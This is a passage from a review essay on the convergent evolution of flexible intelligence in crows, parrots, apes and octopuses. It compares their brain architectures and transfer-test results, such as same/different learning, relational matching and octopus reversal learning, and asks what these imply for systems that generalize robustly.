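# Convergent Evolution of Flexible Intelligence and What It Implies About Architectures for Robust Generalization

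## The question, the animals and the terms

Flexible intelligence is the capacity to solve new problems by reusing or revising earlier learning, across several kinds of task. Apes have it, and much of the evidence suggests that crows and parrots do too. Octopuses and cuttlefish may have some of it. Many biologists treat these as cases of convergent evolution, the separate evolution of a similar trait in lineages whose common ancestor lacked it. The cases bear on whether learning systems in general, including brains and artificial networks, need particular structures to cope well with unfamiliar situations, or whether very different structures can work.

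Parrots and corvids (the crow family) have brains of 1 to 25 grams, while a chimpanzee's weighs about 400. Yet Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose (2024), in *Why birds are smart*, judge these birds equal to chimpanzees in complex cognition, which they take to include planning, causal reasoning and the transfer of learned rules to other tasks. The most direct comparison comes from Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. They gave eight hand-raised ravens an adapted version of a test battery that other researchers had used with chimpanzees and orangutans. The ravens were roughly on par with the apes across the whole battery, but not on every part of it. They did about as well at judging quantities and at reading an experimenter's intentions, slightly worse on causal and communicative tasks, and clearly worse on spatial ones.

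Parrots have done worse on the same battery. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* (Rössler and Auersperg, 2022) reviews a study in which 37 parrots of four species often scored at chance. This result counts against the claim of equality, though perhaps less than it seems to, because the battery's designers based its tasks on problems that humans and apes face in daily life.

The octopus is more distantly related, and the evidence for its intelligence is less secure. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* describes how octopuses solve puzzles, unscrew jar lids and escape from aquarium tanks. But the review *How intelligent is a cephalopod?* (2020) warns that many claims about cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) rest largely on anecdote, and that simpler mechanisms could explain flexible behaviour. Cephalopods are also hard to test because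 tasks designed for land vertebrates are poorly suited to soft-bodied sea animals, as the *NSF Workshop Report* on measuring animal intelligence points out.

### The family tree and the brain plans

The line that led to mammals and the line that led to reptiles and birds split about 320 million years ago. *Earliest amniote tracks recalibrate the timeline of tetrapod evolution* (Long, Niedźwiedzki and colleagues, 2025) collects 30 recent molecular estimates, which infer dates from genetic differences and calibrate them with fossils. Their median is 319 million years, and they range from 308.5 to 334.7 million. The paper also reports clawed footprints in Australian sandstone, between 354 and 359 million years old, that look like those of an early reptile. If an early reptile did make them, the split had happened by about then, which is earlier than the molecular estimates.

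The vertebrate line split from the line that led to octopuses much earlier, over 550 million years ago according to the review *Time in mind*. This date is disputed. Vertebrates and molluscs both belong to the Bilateria, the animals with two-sided symmetry, so the split can be no older than that group. *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa* dates the group to 569 to 582 million years ago. Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals*, reject one of the fossil calibrations that produce such young dates and arrive at roughly 667 to 692 million. Guo, Roper-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Metazoan diversification characterized by elevated rates of evolution*, also consider a timescale on which the Bilateria arose only 545 million years ago. By any of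 these dates, the octopus is far more distantly related to the crow than the chimpanzee is.

The two splits also differ in what the descendants inherited. Birds and mammals both have a pallium, the upper part of the vertebrate forebrain, and biologists regard the two pallia as homologous, meaning inherited from a common ancestor. Molluscs and vertebrates probably did not inherit even a centralized nervous system from their common ancestor. Shigeno, Andrews and colleagues (2018), in *Cephalopod Brains*, report the view that centralization evolved independently more than five times, including in molluscs and in the vertebrates' phylum.

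In mammals, most of the pallium is neocortex (some papers call it isocortex), a sheet of cells with six layers in most places. The sensory, motor and associative areas all lie in this sheet. The associative areas combine information from several sources. They include the prefrontal cortex, which supports working memory and planning.

The bird pallium consists largely of clusters of neurons, with no continuous layered sheet over them. Its neurons are tightly packed, and bird brains hold about twice as many neurons per unit of volume as primate brains. The nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), an unlayered region near the back of the pallium, does much of what the prefrontal cortex does in mammals.

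An octopus brain is a ring of fused ganglia (clusters of nerve cells) around the esophagus, and anatomists divide it into more than 30 lobes. The vertical lobe, with over 25 million cells, is the most involved in forming long-term memories. *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* gives a total of 500 million neurons in the animal, three-fifths of them in the arms and only 45 to 50 million in the central brain, with about 30,000 nerve fibres connecting the brain, the optic lobes and the arms. Shigeno and colleagues find resemblances to vertebrate brain regions, but they also cite the judgement that matching the lobes to those regions one by one is unrealistic.

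### Generalization and how to test for it

Generalization means performing correctly on cases outside training or past experience. Robust generalization holds even when the new cases differ in kind from the training cases. Machine-learning researchers also call this out-of-distribution generalization. In a transfer test, researchers train a subject on some items and then score it on new ones without further teaching.

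Suppose someone learns to drive in one small car, in one town, over one dry summer. If she can then drive down a street she has never seen, she has generalized. If she can also handle an icy road in a loaded van, her generalization is robust, at least in that respect. Her driving exam is a transfer test provided that the route is new to her and the examiner doesn't coach her. On a practised route, she might pass by remembering each turn, and with coaching, nobody could tell what she already knew from what she learned during the exam. The line between a new case and a new kind of case is not sharp (light rain could count as either), so a claim of robustness means little without a description of how the test items differ from the training items.

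Much of the evidence on animal intelligence does not come from transfer tests in this strict sense. In the raven study, a correct choice usually earned food, and after most wrong ones the experimenter showed the bird where the food was. The scores therefore measure how well ravens handle a range of problems with feedback, which is not quite the same as transfer.

Final scores can also hide differences in how quickly animals learn and how well they generalize. *Apes, feathered apes, and pigeons* (Güntürkün, Ströckens and colleagues, 2017) compared primates, corvids and pigeons in five areas where researchers had used very similar procedures. Pigeons reached the primates' level in three of them, including short-term memory. But they took much longer to learn demanding tasks, needed more examples to pick up an abstract rule, and did not easily transfer what they had learned to other kinds of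 stimuli.

Flexible intelligence has to extend across several types of task, so good transfer within one type is not enough. *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity* raises this concern about corvids. Researchers had studied tool use in New Caledonian crows and food hiding in scrub jays, and a specialist adaptation in each species could explain such results without any general ability. Güntürkün and Bugnyar, in *Cognition without Cortex* (2016), consider that explanation too restrictive because corvids also do well on tasks unrelated to hiding food.

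### What "architecture" covers

Architecture is how a brain or network is built and connected. It is distinct from the learning rule, which determines how experience changes those connections, from the goal the system learns to achieve, and from the experience itself. All four affect how a learner generalizes because they can contribute to its inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one pattern over others that fit its data equally well. Suppose that every red light our driver met in practice was at a crossroads. "Stop at red lights" and "stop at red lights at crossroads" would fit her experience equally well. Her inductive bias would determine which rule she learned, and the difference would show only when she reached a red light somewhere else, such as at roadworks.

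So a comparison between a raven and a chimpanzee never isolates the effect of architecture. Pika and colleagues' ravens had lived with people from the age of three weeks, were tested by the people who raised them, and worked for treats they got at no other time. The researchers suggest that upbringing may play a crucial role in such results. Two very different brains might also behave alike because they learn in similar ways. In both birds and mammals, fibres that release the chemical messenger dopamine run densely into the associative areas, where they provide feedback about successful actions. This anatomy may matter mostly because of the learning rule it supports.

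Whether birds and apes have the same architecture depends on what "architecture" means. If it means layers, the neocortex and the NCL are plainly different. If it means wiring, the pattern of connections among regions, bird and mammal brains look much more alike. If it means the division of labour among regions, the NCL and the prefrontal cortex are close counterparts, even though they sit at opposite ends of the forebrain.

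### Three positions

The oldest view is that robust generalization needs specific structures. For most of the twentieth century, the neocortex was thought to be the necessary structure. Birds lack one, so neuroanatomists took much of their behaviour to be reflex. Güntürkün and colleagues report that many cognitive neuroscientists still think a large brain and a neocortex are both crucial. But a defender of the oldest view could concede that the six-layered neocortex is unnecessary and still hold that robust generalization requires some smaller circuit common to birds and mammals.

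The view at the other end is that robust generalization follows from general principles that many structures can satisfy. A system with enough capacity, a suitable learning rule and sufficiently varied experience would generalize well, and the details of its construction would affect speed and efficiency more than the outcome. Octopuses are the obvious example. The neuroscientist Maria Tosches told Quanta Magazine that there are limited ways to build an intelligent brain among vertebrates, but that outside them "it's a wild west." *Evolution of Brains and Computers* discusses the writer Kevin Kelly's related conjecture that the space of possible minds extends well beyond anything evolution has produced, although Kelly still expects some traits of human thinking to be common.

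Between these lies the position that a flexible brain needs a short list of functional features, each of which evolution or an engineer could build in several ways. Güntürkün and colleagues offer the clearest version. Their list has four entries:

- large numbers of associative neurons in the pallium, that is, neurons lying between sensory and motor regions that combine information from several sources
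- an area that works like the prefrontal cortex
- dense dopamine input to the associative areas
- working memory that rests on changing patterns of activity in groups of neurons

They suggest that these features are "hard to replace", since birds and mammals seem to have evolved them separately. They also call the list speculative and leave open whether it applies outside vertebrates.

An octopus has no pallium, so it cannot have associative neurons in one, and the list has to be restated in more abstract terms before anyone can check it against an octopus. But a list that is too abstract can't be tested. If "an area that works like the prefrontal cortex" just means "whatever part of the brain controls flexible behaviour", then every flexible animal has one by definition. A testable claim has to identify the area by something other than its role in flexible behaviour, such as particular inputs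 and connections. The more abstract the list becomes, the closer this position moves to the view that general principles are enough.

### What a comparison between lineages can show

If two lineages share an ability and one of them lacks a certain structure, that structure is not necessary for the ability. Güntürkün and Bugnyar use this reasoning to argue that complex cognition does not require a layered cortex, since corvids and parrots match primates in cognition but, like all birds, don't have one.

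The inference is valid, but both premises, that the ability is the same and that the structure is missing, need care. Güntürkün and Bugnyar themselves point out that similar behaviour need not come from the same cognitive mechanism. The 2016 argument about missing structure also now needs narrowing, because later work found layers and columns throughout the sensory part of the bird pallium, which makes up more than half of the pallium's volume. Birds lack layering only in the associative and motor areas. The evidence still supports the conclusion that complex cognition does not require layered associative cortex, but it leaves open whether complex cognition requires layered sensory areas.

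This argument doesn't depend on separate evolution, because a counterexample counts whatever its ancestry. Ancestry does matter when we infer that flexible animals need a feature because they share it. Crows and apes might share a feature only because both inherited it, and researchers still dispute how independent their brains are. The octopus is therefore especially valuable, even though the behavioural evidence is thin. *The Current State of Cephalopod Science* argues that comparing cephalopods with mammals and birds lets researchers infer the prerequisites of cognition with less bias from shared ancestry.

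A feature that evolved separately in several intelligent lineages may be necessary for flexible intelligence, but its separate origins don't prove that it is. The number of lineages is small, and researchers may yet find an intelligent animal that lacks the feature. The feature may also be common to all kinds of brains, regardless of the animal's intelligence. Güntürkün and colleagues raise this problem about the large-scale wiring that pigeons share with mammals, because many species have the same kind of network regardless of how well they perform on cognitive tests. They want researchers to compare more and less capable species within the same class of vertebrates.

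Sufficiency is even harder to show. Someone would have to add a set of features to a system that lacked the ability and see the ability appear, which no comparison of existing animals does. Such comparisons can show that a feature is not enough, and they come close to showing this for two of the four features listed. Pigeons have an NCL with dense dopamine input, yet they transfer what they learn less readily than crows do. Crocodiles also have an NCL with dense dopamine input, though a tiny one, and nobody has reported anything like corvid cognition in a reptile.

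## Transfer tests in crows, parrots and primates

To test whether crows generalize better than pigeons, researchers have to give both the same task under the same conditions. They have done this most thoroughly with the same/different task, in which an animal must report whether two items match, whatever the items are. *Issues in the Comparative Cognition of Abstract-Concept Learning*, by Katz, Wright and Bodily, describes the version their group gave to rhesus monkeys, capuchin monkeys and pigeons.

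### Enlarging the training set

The animal saw two pictures, one above the other, and a white rectangle. If the pictures matched, touching or pecking the lower one earned a reward. If they didn't, the rectangle was the correct choice. An animal that responded at random would be right half the time.

The first training set had eight pictures, which make 64 ordered pairs, 8 matching and 56 non-matching. Once an animal had learned these, the researchers ran six test sessions, each with 90 trials on the training pictures and 10 on pictures the animal had never seen. No test picture appeared in more than one trial, so the animal could not learn the right answer for it. The researchers then repeatedly doubled the training set and retrained the animal, with a transfer test at every size except 16. The monkeys went up to 128 pictures and the pigeons to 1,024.

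Doubling the set of training pictures makes memorizing the pairs much less practical. A set of *n* pictures makes *n*² pairs, so 128 pictures make 16,384, while the rule "same or not" covers any number of them. After 3,000 to 4,000 trials with the first eight pictures, monkeys and pigeons knew the training pairs well but scored only 50% on new ones, apparently because they had memorized particular pairs instead of learning a rule. Their scores on new pictures rose as the set grew. The researchers call it full concept learning when an animal does as well on new pictures as on the training pictures, here about 80 to 85% correct.

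Wright and Kelly (2017), in *Comparative approaches to same/different abstract-concept learning*, compare these results with those of two corvids, Clark's nutcrackers and black-billed magpies, on the same task:

| Species | Score on new pictures after training on 8 | Set size at full transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Rhesus and capuchin monkeys | 50% (chance) | 128 |
| Pigeons | 50% (chance) | 256 |
| Clark's nutcrackers | 66% | 128 |
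| Black-billed magpies | above chance | 128 |

The monkeys and pigeons had their next transfer test at 32 pictures, so they first showed transfer at that size or later. *Concept learning set-size functions for Clark's nutcrackers* (2016) reports that the nutcrackers' transfer rose linearly with the logarithm of set size, so each doubling of the set raised their score on new pictures by about the same amount.

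Wright and Kelly had expected nutcrackers to do well because these birds hide thousands of pine seeds and find them again months later. Magpies depend much less on stored food, yet the ten magpies they tested learned the concept just as readily. *Corvids Outperform Pigeons and Primates in Learning a Basic Concept* (2017) treats this as a refutation of the food-hiding explanation and suggests that skill with relations is built into the neural architecture of these corvids. The experiments don't establish that the skill is built in, because the species also differed in earlier experience (the nutcrackers came from the wild, for example).

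The corvids' early lead also calls for some caution, because partial transfer is inconclusive by Katz and colleagues' own standard. An animal that scores 66% might be using the rule some of the time and relying on resemblances to familiar pictures the rest of the time. The evidence of full transfer at 128 pictures is much stronger.

To test whether many thousands of trials were enough to teach the rule, the researchers trained other pigeons and one rhesus monkey on the same eight pictures throughout, with as much practice as the main group. The pigeons never transferred the rule. The monkey improved on its second and third tests, then fell back to chance on the fourth. So extra practice was not enough, at least for pigeons, but variety in the training pictures did help. Human ratings of how similar the test pictures were to the training pictures had little or no correlation with the animals'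 scores. This counts against simple resemblance as the explanation, if the animals see similarity roughly as people do.

### Why pigeons lag

Pigeons have the same general brain plan as crows, including an NCL, but they needed twice as many pictures for full transfer. The training procedure may explain part of this gap. Other experiments, in which pigeons started with 32 or 64 pictures, suggested that starting with a very small set had held the main group back. *Concept learning set-size functions for Clark's nutcrackers* therefore concludes that all these species can learn the concept with roughly 64 to 128 pictures, at least under some conditions.

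A related task shows what the pigeons may have been doing. In matching-to-sample, an animal sees a sample and must choose whichever of two comparison items matches it. Katz and colleagues describe an experiment in which Wright trained pigeons with three cartoons, an apple, a duck and a bunch of grapes. These can form 12 displays, and each bird trained on only six. A pigeon could earn full marks in training in any of three ways:

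- by memorizing each whole display and where to peck
- by learning a separate rule for each item, such as "if the sample is a duck, choose the duck"
- by learning to choose whatever matches

The other six displays contained the same three cartoons, so a pigeon that had learned a separate rule for each item would also succeed on them, but one that had memorized whole displays would fail. Only a pigeon that had learned the general rule would succeed with new cartoons.

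Wright found that what the birds learned depended on how many times they had to peck the sample before choosing. Those that pecked it once or not at all failed on both the untrained displays and the new cartoons, so they had memorized the training displays. Those that had to peck it 20 times did as well on new cartoons as on the training ones.

Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, describe a later experiment in which pigeons trained with only two items did not transfer, even though they had to peck the sample 20 times. Two items make only four displays, which are easy to memorize. With three items, the pigeons transferred about as well as monkeys that had trained with two items and had to respond to the sample only once. Both species transferred when the new items were a colour and a shape, but not when they were two shapes. Colombo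 and Scarf conclude that species differ mainly in how carefully an experimenter has to set up the conditions.

Pigeons, then, have an inductive bias toward memorizing whole displays, but different training can overcome it. The brain plan that birds share doesn't determine how well a bird generalizes, since transfer depends on training even among pigeons. Finer differences between crow and pigeon brains may still explain why pigeons have such a strong bias toward memorizing.

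Pigeons can also appear to have learned "same" and "different" when they have learned something else. They do well with large arrays of pictures and transfer to new arrays. *Mechanisms of same–different conceptualization* (2021) attributes this to the amount of visual variety in the array, measured as entropy, a cue that baboons and human adults also use. When researchers cut the arrays to two pictures, the pigeons either fell to chance or answered "same", which is why Katz and colleagues insist on testing with two items.

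Researchers still disagree about whether these animals have a same/different concept. Wright, Kelly and Katz (2021), in *Same/different concept learning by primates and birds*, point out that all five species eventually scored high on new pictures. *Learning same and different relations* (2021) argues that a sense of similarity is widespread among animals but that abstract representations of "same" and "different" are not. For the study of generalization, the scores on new items matter more than whether we call the underlying ability a concept.

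### Items of a new kind

Success in these experiments does not by itself show robust generalization, because the new stimuli were still pictures, like those used in training. Transfer can depend on how much the new stimuli differ from the training ones. In *Auditory Same/Different Concept Learning and Generalization in Black-Capped Chickadees (Poecile atricapillus)*, Hoeschele, Cook and colleagues (2012) trained chickadees to tell sequences of identical notes from sequences of different ones. The birds transferred to new notes within the training pitch range, but only to a limited extent outside it.

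The grey parrot Alex faced test items that differed more from his training items. In *Acquisition of the same/different concept by an African Grey parrot (Psittacus erithacus)*, Pepperberg (1987) showed him two objects and asked "What's same?" or "What's different?" He had to answer aloud with "color", "shape" or "mah-mah", his word for material. For a red wooden triangle and a green rawhide triangle, the answer to "What's same?" would be "shape". Alex trained only on objects that were red, green or blue, triangular or square, and made of wood or rawhide. The tests included toy cars, a pink woollen pompom, and other objects whose colours, shapes or materials he could not name.

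On his first answers to pairs containing new objects, Alex was right 79 times out of 96 (82%), compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three categories. He scored lower, 70%, on pairs of more familiar objects. Pepperberg suggests he paid closer attention to the new objects because he could keep and chew them if he answered correctly.

Alex might have ignored the question and named whichever property stood out, so Pepperberg included pairs for which two of the three answers were correct. A bird that ignored the question would tend to give the one wrong answer. Alex's first answer was correct 49 times out of 55, or 89%, against 67% by chance. Pepperberg also guarded against accidental cues. The people who showed Alex the objects had never trained him on this task, and Pepperberg, who judged what he said, sat with her back to him and didn't know which objects he was seeing.

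These first-trial results are good, but they come from one bird with unusual training. Alex had been learning English labels since 1977 and took nine months to learn to say "mah-mah". Pepperberg could not determine whether he would have managed the task without this language-like training.

### Matching one relation to another

In relational matching, the sample is a pair of items, and the animal has to choose another pair whose members have the same relation. If the sample is two circles, the correct choice might be two crosses. If the sample is a circle and a square, the correct choice might be a cross and a triangle. No item in the correct pair appears in the sample, so the animal can't succeed by matching individual items.

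In *Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning*, Smirnova, Zorina and colleagues (2015) tested two hooded crows that had trained only on ordinary matching by colour, shape and number of items. Each test session contained 36 trials that the crows could solve by matching items and 12 that required them to match relations. On the relational trials, the crows got food whichever card they chose, so they could not learn the correct choice from the rewards. There were eight sessions each for size, shape and colour, and chance performance was 50%.

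In the first sessions of all phases combined, one crow was right on 75% of the relational trials and the other on 81%. Over all eight sessions, they averaged 69% and 75%. The first crow did worst on colour, at 61%. Neither crow's accuracy changed significantly over the sessions, which is consistent with their having had the ability before the test. Every trial in the shape and colour phases used a new combination of items as its sample, although individual shapes and colours recurred.

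*Analogical reasoning in amazons* (Obozova, Smirnova and colleagues, 2015) repeated the design with two young orange-winged amazon parrots. The birds needed 1,152 and 1,876 trials of ordinary matching before the tests began. In the relational tests, both chose correctly about 70 to 80% of the time. Before these two studies, only apes had matched relations after training on ordinary matching alone. Monkeys have also learned to match relations, but with direct training on that task.

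Dymond and Stewart (2016), in *Relational and Analogical Reasoning in Comparative Cognition*, list weaknesses in the crow study. The crows might have heard or smelled the live mealworms under the correct card, or moved quickly from the wrong cup to the right one. The experimenters also did not report how well independent observers agreed about the birds' choices. The mealworm objection is reasonable for the ordinary trials but weak for the relational ones, because both cups held worms in those trials.

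Dymond and Stewart also discuss a deeper criticism by the psychologist Jennifer Vonk, that a crow might see each card as a single pattern and learn something like "one colour goes with one colour, and two with two", without comparing any relations. Song (2024) notes in *Stimulus-dependent emergence of understanding the same–different concept in budgerigars* that others have raised the same doubt about the parrots and even about primates. If Vonk is right, "analogical" is too strong a word for what the crows did. But a crow using such a rule would still have applied it to combinations it had never seen, without being told whether it was right, so most of the evidence for transfer would still hold.

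Dymond and Stewart argue that human analogy requires more than matching relations, even if crows can do that. A child who hears that Mr. X is taller than Mr. Y can say who is shorter without seeing either of them. People can apply relations to things whose physical properties don't indicate those relations, and Dymond and Stewart find no convincing demonstration that other animals can do this.

The small samples are a separate problem. Testing two crows cannot show how common an ability is among crows, or whether crows are better at it than parrots or apes. It can show that a crow's brain is capable of the task, if the birds' scores are too high to be luck and the experimenters have ruled out other cues. That is enough to argue that some mammalian structure is unnecessary, but far from enough to rank species.

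### Predicting samples and finding the odd shape

Kea are parrots from the mountains of New Zealand. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Kea show three signatures of domain-general statistical inference*, tested whether six of them could judge which of two jars was more likely to yield a token they could exchange for food. An experimenter drew one token from each jar and held out two closed hands, and the bird chose one. Chance was 50%, and Bastos and Taylor counted 15 or more correct choices in the first 20 trials as success.

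Three of the six kea succeeded when one jar held 100 rewarding and 20 unrewarding tokens and the other held the reverse. A bird could pass this test by choosing the jar with more rewarding tokens, so the next test used 20 rewarding tokens in each jar, with 100 unrewarding tokens in one and 4 in the other. Four kea passed. A bird could pass this second test by avoiding the jar with more unrewarding tokens, so a third test used 63 unrewarding tokens in each jar, with 57 rewarding tokens in one and 3 in the other. All six kea passed.

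Bastos and Taylor then put a barrier halfway down each jar so that the experimenter could reach only the tokens above it. Five of the six kea passed both versions of this test, choosing according to the tokens within reach. In the last experiment, one person repeatedly picked out rewarding tokens from a jar where they were rare, while another drew them blindly from a jar where they were common. Both people then drew from jars with equal numbers of each token, and three kea preferred the person who had picked out the rare tokens.

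Across conditions, the kea were right on 72% of their first trials. The first trials matter because the kea had feedback later, and between tests they practised until they got 17 out of 20 right. In the first part of the experiment, they took 120 trials on average to reach that level.

Bastos and Taylor call the evidence that kea use proportions conclusive, but the birds could have passed every comparison with unequal odds just by preferring more rewarding tokens and fewer unrewarding ones. In each of these comparisons, the better jar had at least as many rewarding tokens within reach as the other jar, and no more unrewarding ones. A stricter test would offer one jar with more rewarding tokens and another with better odds.

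Three months later, *Addendum* (Bastos and Taylor, 2020) disclosed a further problem, that the kea might sometimes have seen a token between the experimenter's fingers. Independent coders checked the 432 trials in which the video showed both hands and found 10 where this could have happened. That is a low rate, but the coders could not check the other 288 trials in the same way.

Giraffes have since passed a similar test with food. According to *Giraffes make decisions based on statistical information*, they needed an average of 1.2 sessions to master the first task, compared with 3.9 for the kea. Giraffes may be more intelligent than people assume, or the task may not require much flexible intelligence.

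*Crows recognize geometric regularity* (Schmidbauer, Hahn and Nieder, 2025) gives clearer evidence from first encounters. The researchers trained two carrion crows to find the odd one out among six shapes on a screen. In training, the odd shape differed from the others in shape, colour or pattern, and the crows never had to tell one quadrilateral from another. The researchers then showed them six quadrilaterals, one of which had a corner out of place. Chance was 16.7%. The crows scored 50% and 60% in their first 10 trials with these shapes, and 48% and 57% in the first 60, which presented each combination of odd shape, position and format for the first time.

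The crows found the odd shape more easily when the quadrilaterals were more regular, with right angles, parallel sides or symmetry. Although every correct choice earned food, the crows probably did not learn this pattern during the test, because they showed it in both early and later trials.

Baboons had failed to show the same effect in an earlier study, but the two experiments differed too much to conclude that crows see geometry better than monkeys do. Schmidbauer and colleagues moved the corner by 75% of the average distance between corners, while the baboons had to detect a shift of 33%. The crows also had to meet a stricter standard in training. *A geometric shape regularity effect in the human brain* describes the data on other primates as scarce.

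### Planning, test batteries and the water tube

Several of the best-known results on bird intelligence do not depend on first-trial performance with new items. In Kabadayi and Osvath's (2017) planning experiment, which Güntürkün and colleagues summarize, ravens passed up a small immediate reward for a tool or a token. The next day, they used the tool or traded the token to get a larger reward. Ravens do not barter in the wild, so a specialized instinct is an unlikely explanation. But the birds had to know already what the tool and token were good for, and simple associative-learning models can produce similar choices.

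The ravens that matched apes on most of the Primate Cognition Test Battery also received feedback, but the battery is useful because its range of problems can show where a species is strong or weak. According to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, it has 16 tasks, and researchers have used all or part of it with species from bonobos to mouse lemurs.

The dispute about the "Aesop's fable" task also centres on feedback. A bird drops stones into a tube of water to bring floating food within reach. Variations test whether it prefers objects that sink to ones that float, or a tube of water to a tube of sand. Corvids often come to choose well, and some researchers have taken this as a sign that the birds understand something about how water rises. Hennefield and colleagues (2018) pooled the corvid results in a meta-analysis and attributed the birds' success to trial and error.

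Defenders of causal understanding can cite a version of the task that crows fail. Jelbert and colleagues (2014) gave New Caledonian crows a tube with a hidden connection to a neighbouring tube, so that stones dropped into one raised the food in the other. The crows did not learn to choose the connected tube, even though it brought the food closer just as reliably. If they learned only from results, they should have learned to choose it. The failure is suggestive but not decisive, because trial-and-error learning may be harder when the food moves in a different place from the stone.

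## Learning tests in octopuses and cuttlefish

Researchers have given octopuses and cuttlefish very few transfer tests of the kind that crows and parrots have passed. Most experiments measure how well they learn with feedback, often in fewer than ten animals. According to *The Current State of Cephalopod Science*, biologists have detailed information on only about 60 of the roughly 800 known species, and much of the learning research has used just one, the common octopus.

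### Reversal learning

In reversal learning, an animal chooses between two options, such as a horizontal and a vertical rectangle, and gets food for choosing one. Once it chooses correctly most of the time, the researchers reward the other option instead. In serial reversal learning, they switch the rewarded option again each time the animal learns the new arrangement.

An animal that has learned only "the horizontal one has food" must unlearn this after every swap, so the fifth swap should be about as hard as the first. But an animal might learn a general strategy of staying with whichever option had food last time and switching after a failure, and it would then need only one error to discover each swap. If errors fall from one swap to the next, the animal may be gradually learning this kind of strategy.

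In the 1960s, researchers tested octopuses on reversal learning, in which the rewarded and unrewarded choices are repeatedly swapped, and got mixed results. In a 1964 experiment, ten octopuses completed between 7 and 14 reversals each. Their scores improved, and one animal got down to a single error. In two experiments from 1962, octopuses did worse on later reversals. Bublitz, Weinhold and colleagues (2017), in *Reconsideration of Serial Visual Reversal Learning in Octopus*, identify three problems with the older work. Many researchers gave octopuses an electric shock for a wrong choice, so an animal that followed the old rule after a reversal was shocked and often stopped responding. To prevent this, some researchers first showed the newly rewarded shape alone, which taught the animal the new answer before the test began. The experimenters also probably lowered the shapes into the tank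 by hand in view of the octopus, which might have picked up cues from them.

Some evidence supports the worry that experimenters gave the octopuses cues. *A Review of Simultaneous Visual Discrimination as a Method of Training Octopuses* (Boal, 1996) describes training four octopuses from behind a barrier and finding no evidence that they learned. In a later experiment with eight octopuses, only one improved significantly over 80 trials. Two of the eight did better on the days when a guest experimenter presented the shapes than on the days that followed. But a 1963 experiment used a motor to move the shapes, and the octopuses' scores still rose, in one pair from about 55% to 90%, so hand cues can't explain all of the older results.

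Some apparent learning was also preference. Researchers rewarded six octopuses at random, and in 21 of 22 trials the animals chose a vertical rectangle moving up and down. An experimenter who had rewarded that choice could easily have mistaken the preference for learning.

Bublitz, Weinhold and colleagues tried to remove these problems. They showed the shapes on a monitor, hid the experimenter behind curtains, and used neither shocks nor pre-training. To pass each stage, an octopus had to choose correctly at least 80% of the time in two sessions of 16 to 20 trials. All four octopuses learned the original task, but they differed greatly after that:

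- One completed four reversals, with 305, 93, 90 and 28 errors.
- One completed a single reversal and failed the second.
- Two never completed a reversal. One of them was right on only 42% of 1,463 trials, apparently because it kept choosing a shape it preferred.

Part of the first octopus's fall to 28 errors may come from weaker memory rather than learning to learn. At the start of each of the first three reversals, the octopus scored far below chance because it kept choosing the previously rewarded shape. At the start of the fourth, it scored at about chance, which Bublitz and colleagues think might mean that it no longer remembered which shape had been rewarded. An animal that has forgotten the old rule makes fewer errors after a swap than one that still follows it. On a fifth reversal, the octopus made 102 errors before it stopped cooperating, probably because of old age.

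### The effect of signalling errors

The same laboratory then tried a seemingly easier task, choosing between a tube on the left and one on the right. Bublitz, Dehnhardt and Hanke (2021), in *Reversal of a Spatial Discrimination Task in the Common Octopus (Octopus vulgaris)*, report that two octopuses failed to learn the original task, before any reversal, in 40 sessions. A correct choice brought food, while a wrong one only dimmed the monitor. When the researchers began lowering a black plastic rod into the tank after every error, the two animals learned the task within five and seven more sessions. Four new octopuses that received this signal from the start needed 7 to 13 sessions.

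All six went on to complete at least two reversals:

| Octopus | Reversals completed | Errors on first reversal | Fewest errors on any reversal | Errors on last completed reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal added after 40 sessions | 13 | 113 | 13 | 35 |
| Signal added after 40 sessions | 5 | 47 | 31 | 62 |
| Signal from the start | 9 | 94 | 7 | 21 |
| Signal from the start | 5 | 60 | 29 | 33 |
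| Signal from the start | 4 | 122 | 42 | 42 |
| Signal from the start | 2 | 91 | 46 | 46 |

The best result, seven errors, is better than it looks because the octopus still passed at the first opportunity. Passing required a score of at least 80% in two consecutive sessions of 20 trials, which allowed up to eight errors in total. The octopus must have changed its choice soon after the swap, as expected under the general strategy, although it made 21 errors on each of its last two reversals.

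Without the rod, the researchers might have concluded that octopuses can hardly learn left from right. Colombo and Scarf's point about pigeons and training conditions seems to apply to octopuses at least as strongly. The evidence that the signal itself helped is less complete, because no comparison group continued without it. But the first two animals had made no visible progress before they received it, and the four newcomers all learned fairly quickly with it.

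Cuttlefish may do even better than octopuses at reversal learning. Bublitz and colleagues describe a 2003 experiment on choosing between left and right, in which one cuttlefish completed eight reversals and two got down to one or two errors. The cuttlefish were trying to escape a chamber where they couldn't settle on the bottom, which may have motivated them more than food motivated the octopuses. Cockroaches using smells as cues have also got down to a single error, so a very good score on this test is not a sign of exceptional intelligence.

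### A box in a hole and a crab in a mirror

Reversal experiments change which option is rewarded but keep the options the same. Richter, Hochner and Kuba (2016), in *Pull or Push?*, changed the physical problem. They trained seven octopuses to open an L-shaped box with shrimp inside. Then they put one arm of the L through a tight hole in a partition, with the other arm pointing up on the far side. An octopus's first instinct is to pull hard, but that didn't work. It had to ease the corner of the box through the hole.

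Once an octopus could do this reliably, the researchers replaced the clear partition with an opaque one. They then turned the box so that the outer arm pointed down, and later varied its direction at random among up, down, left and right. All seven octopuses eventually passed every stage. As a group, they slowed down significantly when the partition became opaque and again when the box was upside down, but they adapted quickly. Five passed the upside-down stage on the first day, and six did the same in the random stage.

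The octopuses succeeded about as often with the new directions, left and right, as with the two they had practised, which makes this close to a transfer test. But they had five minutes for each trial, and an octopus that kept moving the box around until it came through would do well whichever way the box pointed. Richter and colleagues argue that the animals had developed a generalized strategy by the last stage, and think it very likely that this strategy involved trial and error. Searching flexibly for the right movement is useful in unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't require any knowledge of the box's shape.

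A newer experiment offers better evidence from first attempts. Kieseler, Maechler and colleagues (2026), in *Octopus bimaculoides can learn to utilize a mirror to localize a reward*, first had three octopuses look for a live crab in a jar visible only in a mirror. All three initially went to the reflection, but after 10 to 12 trials they had learned to go directly to the jar.

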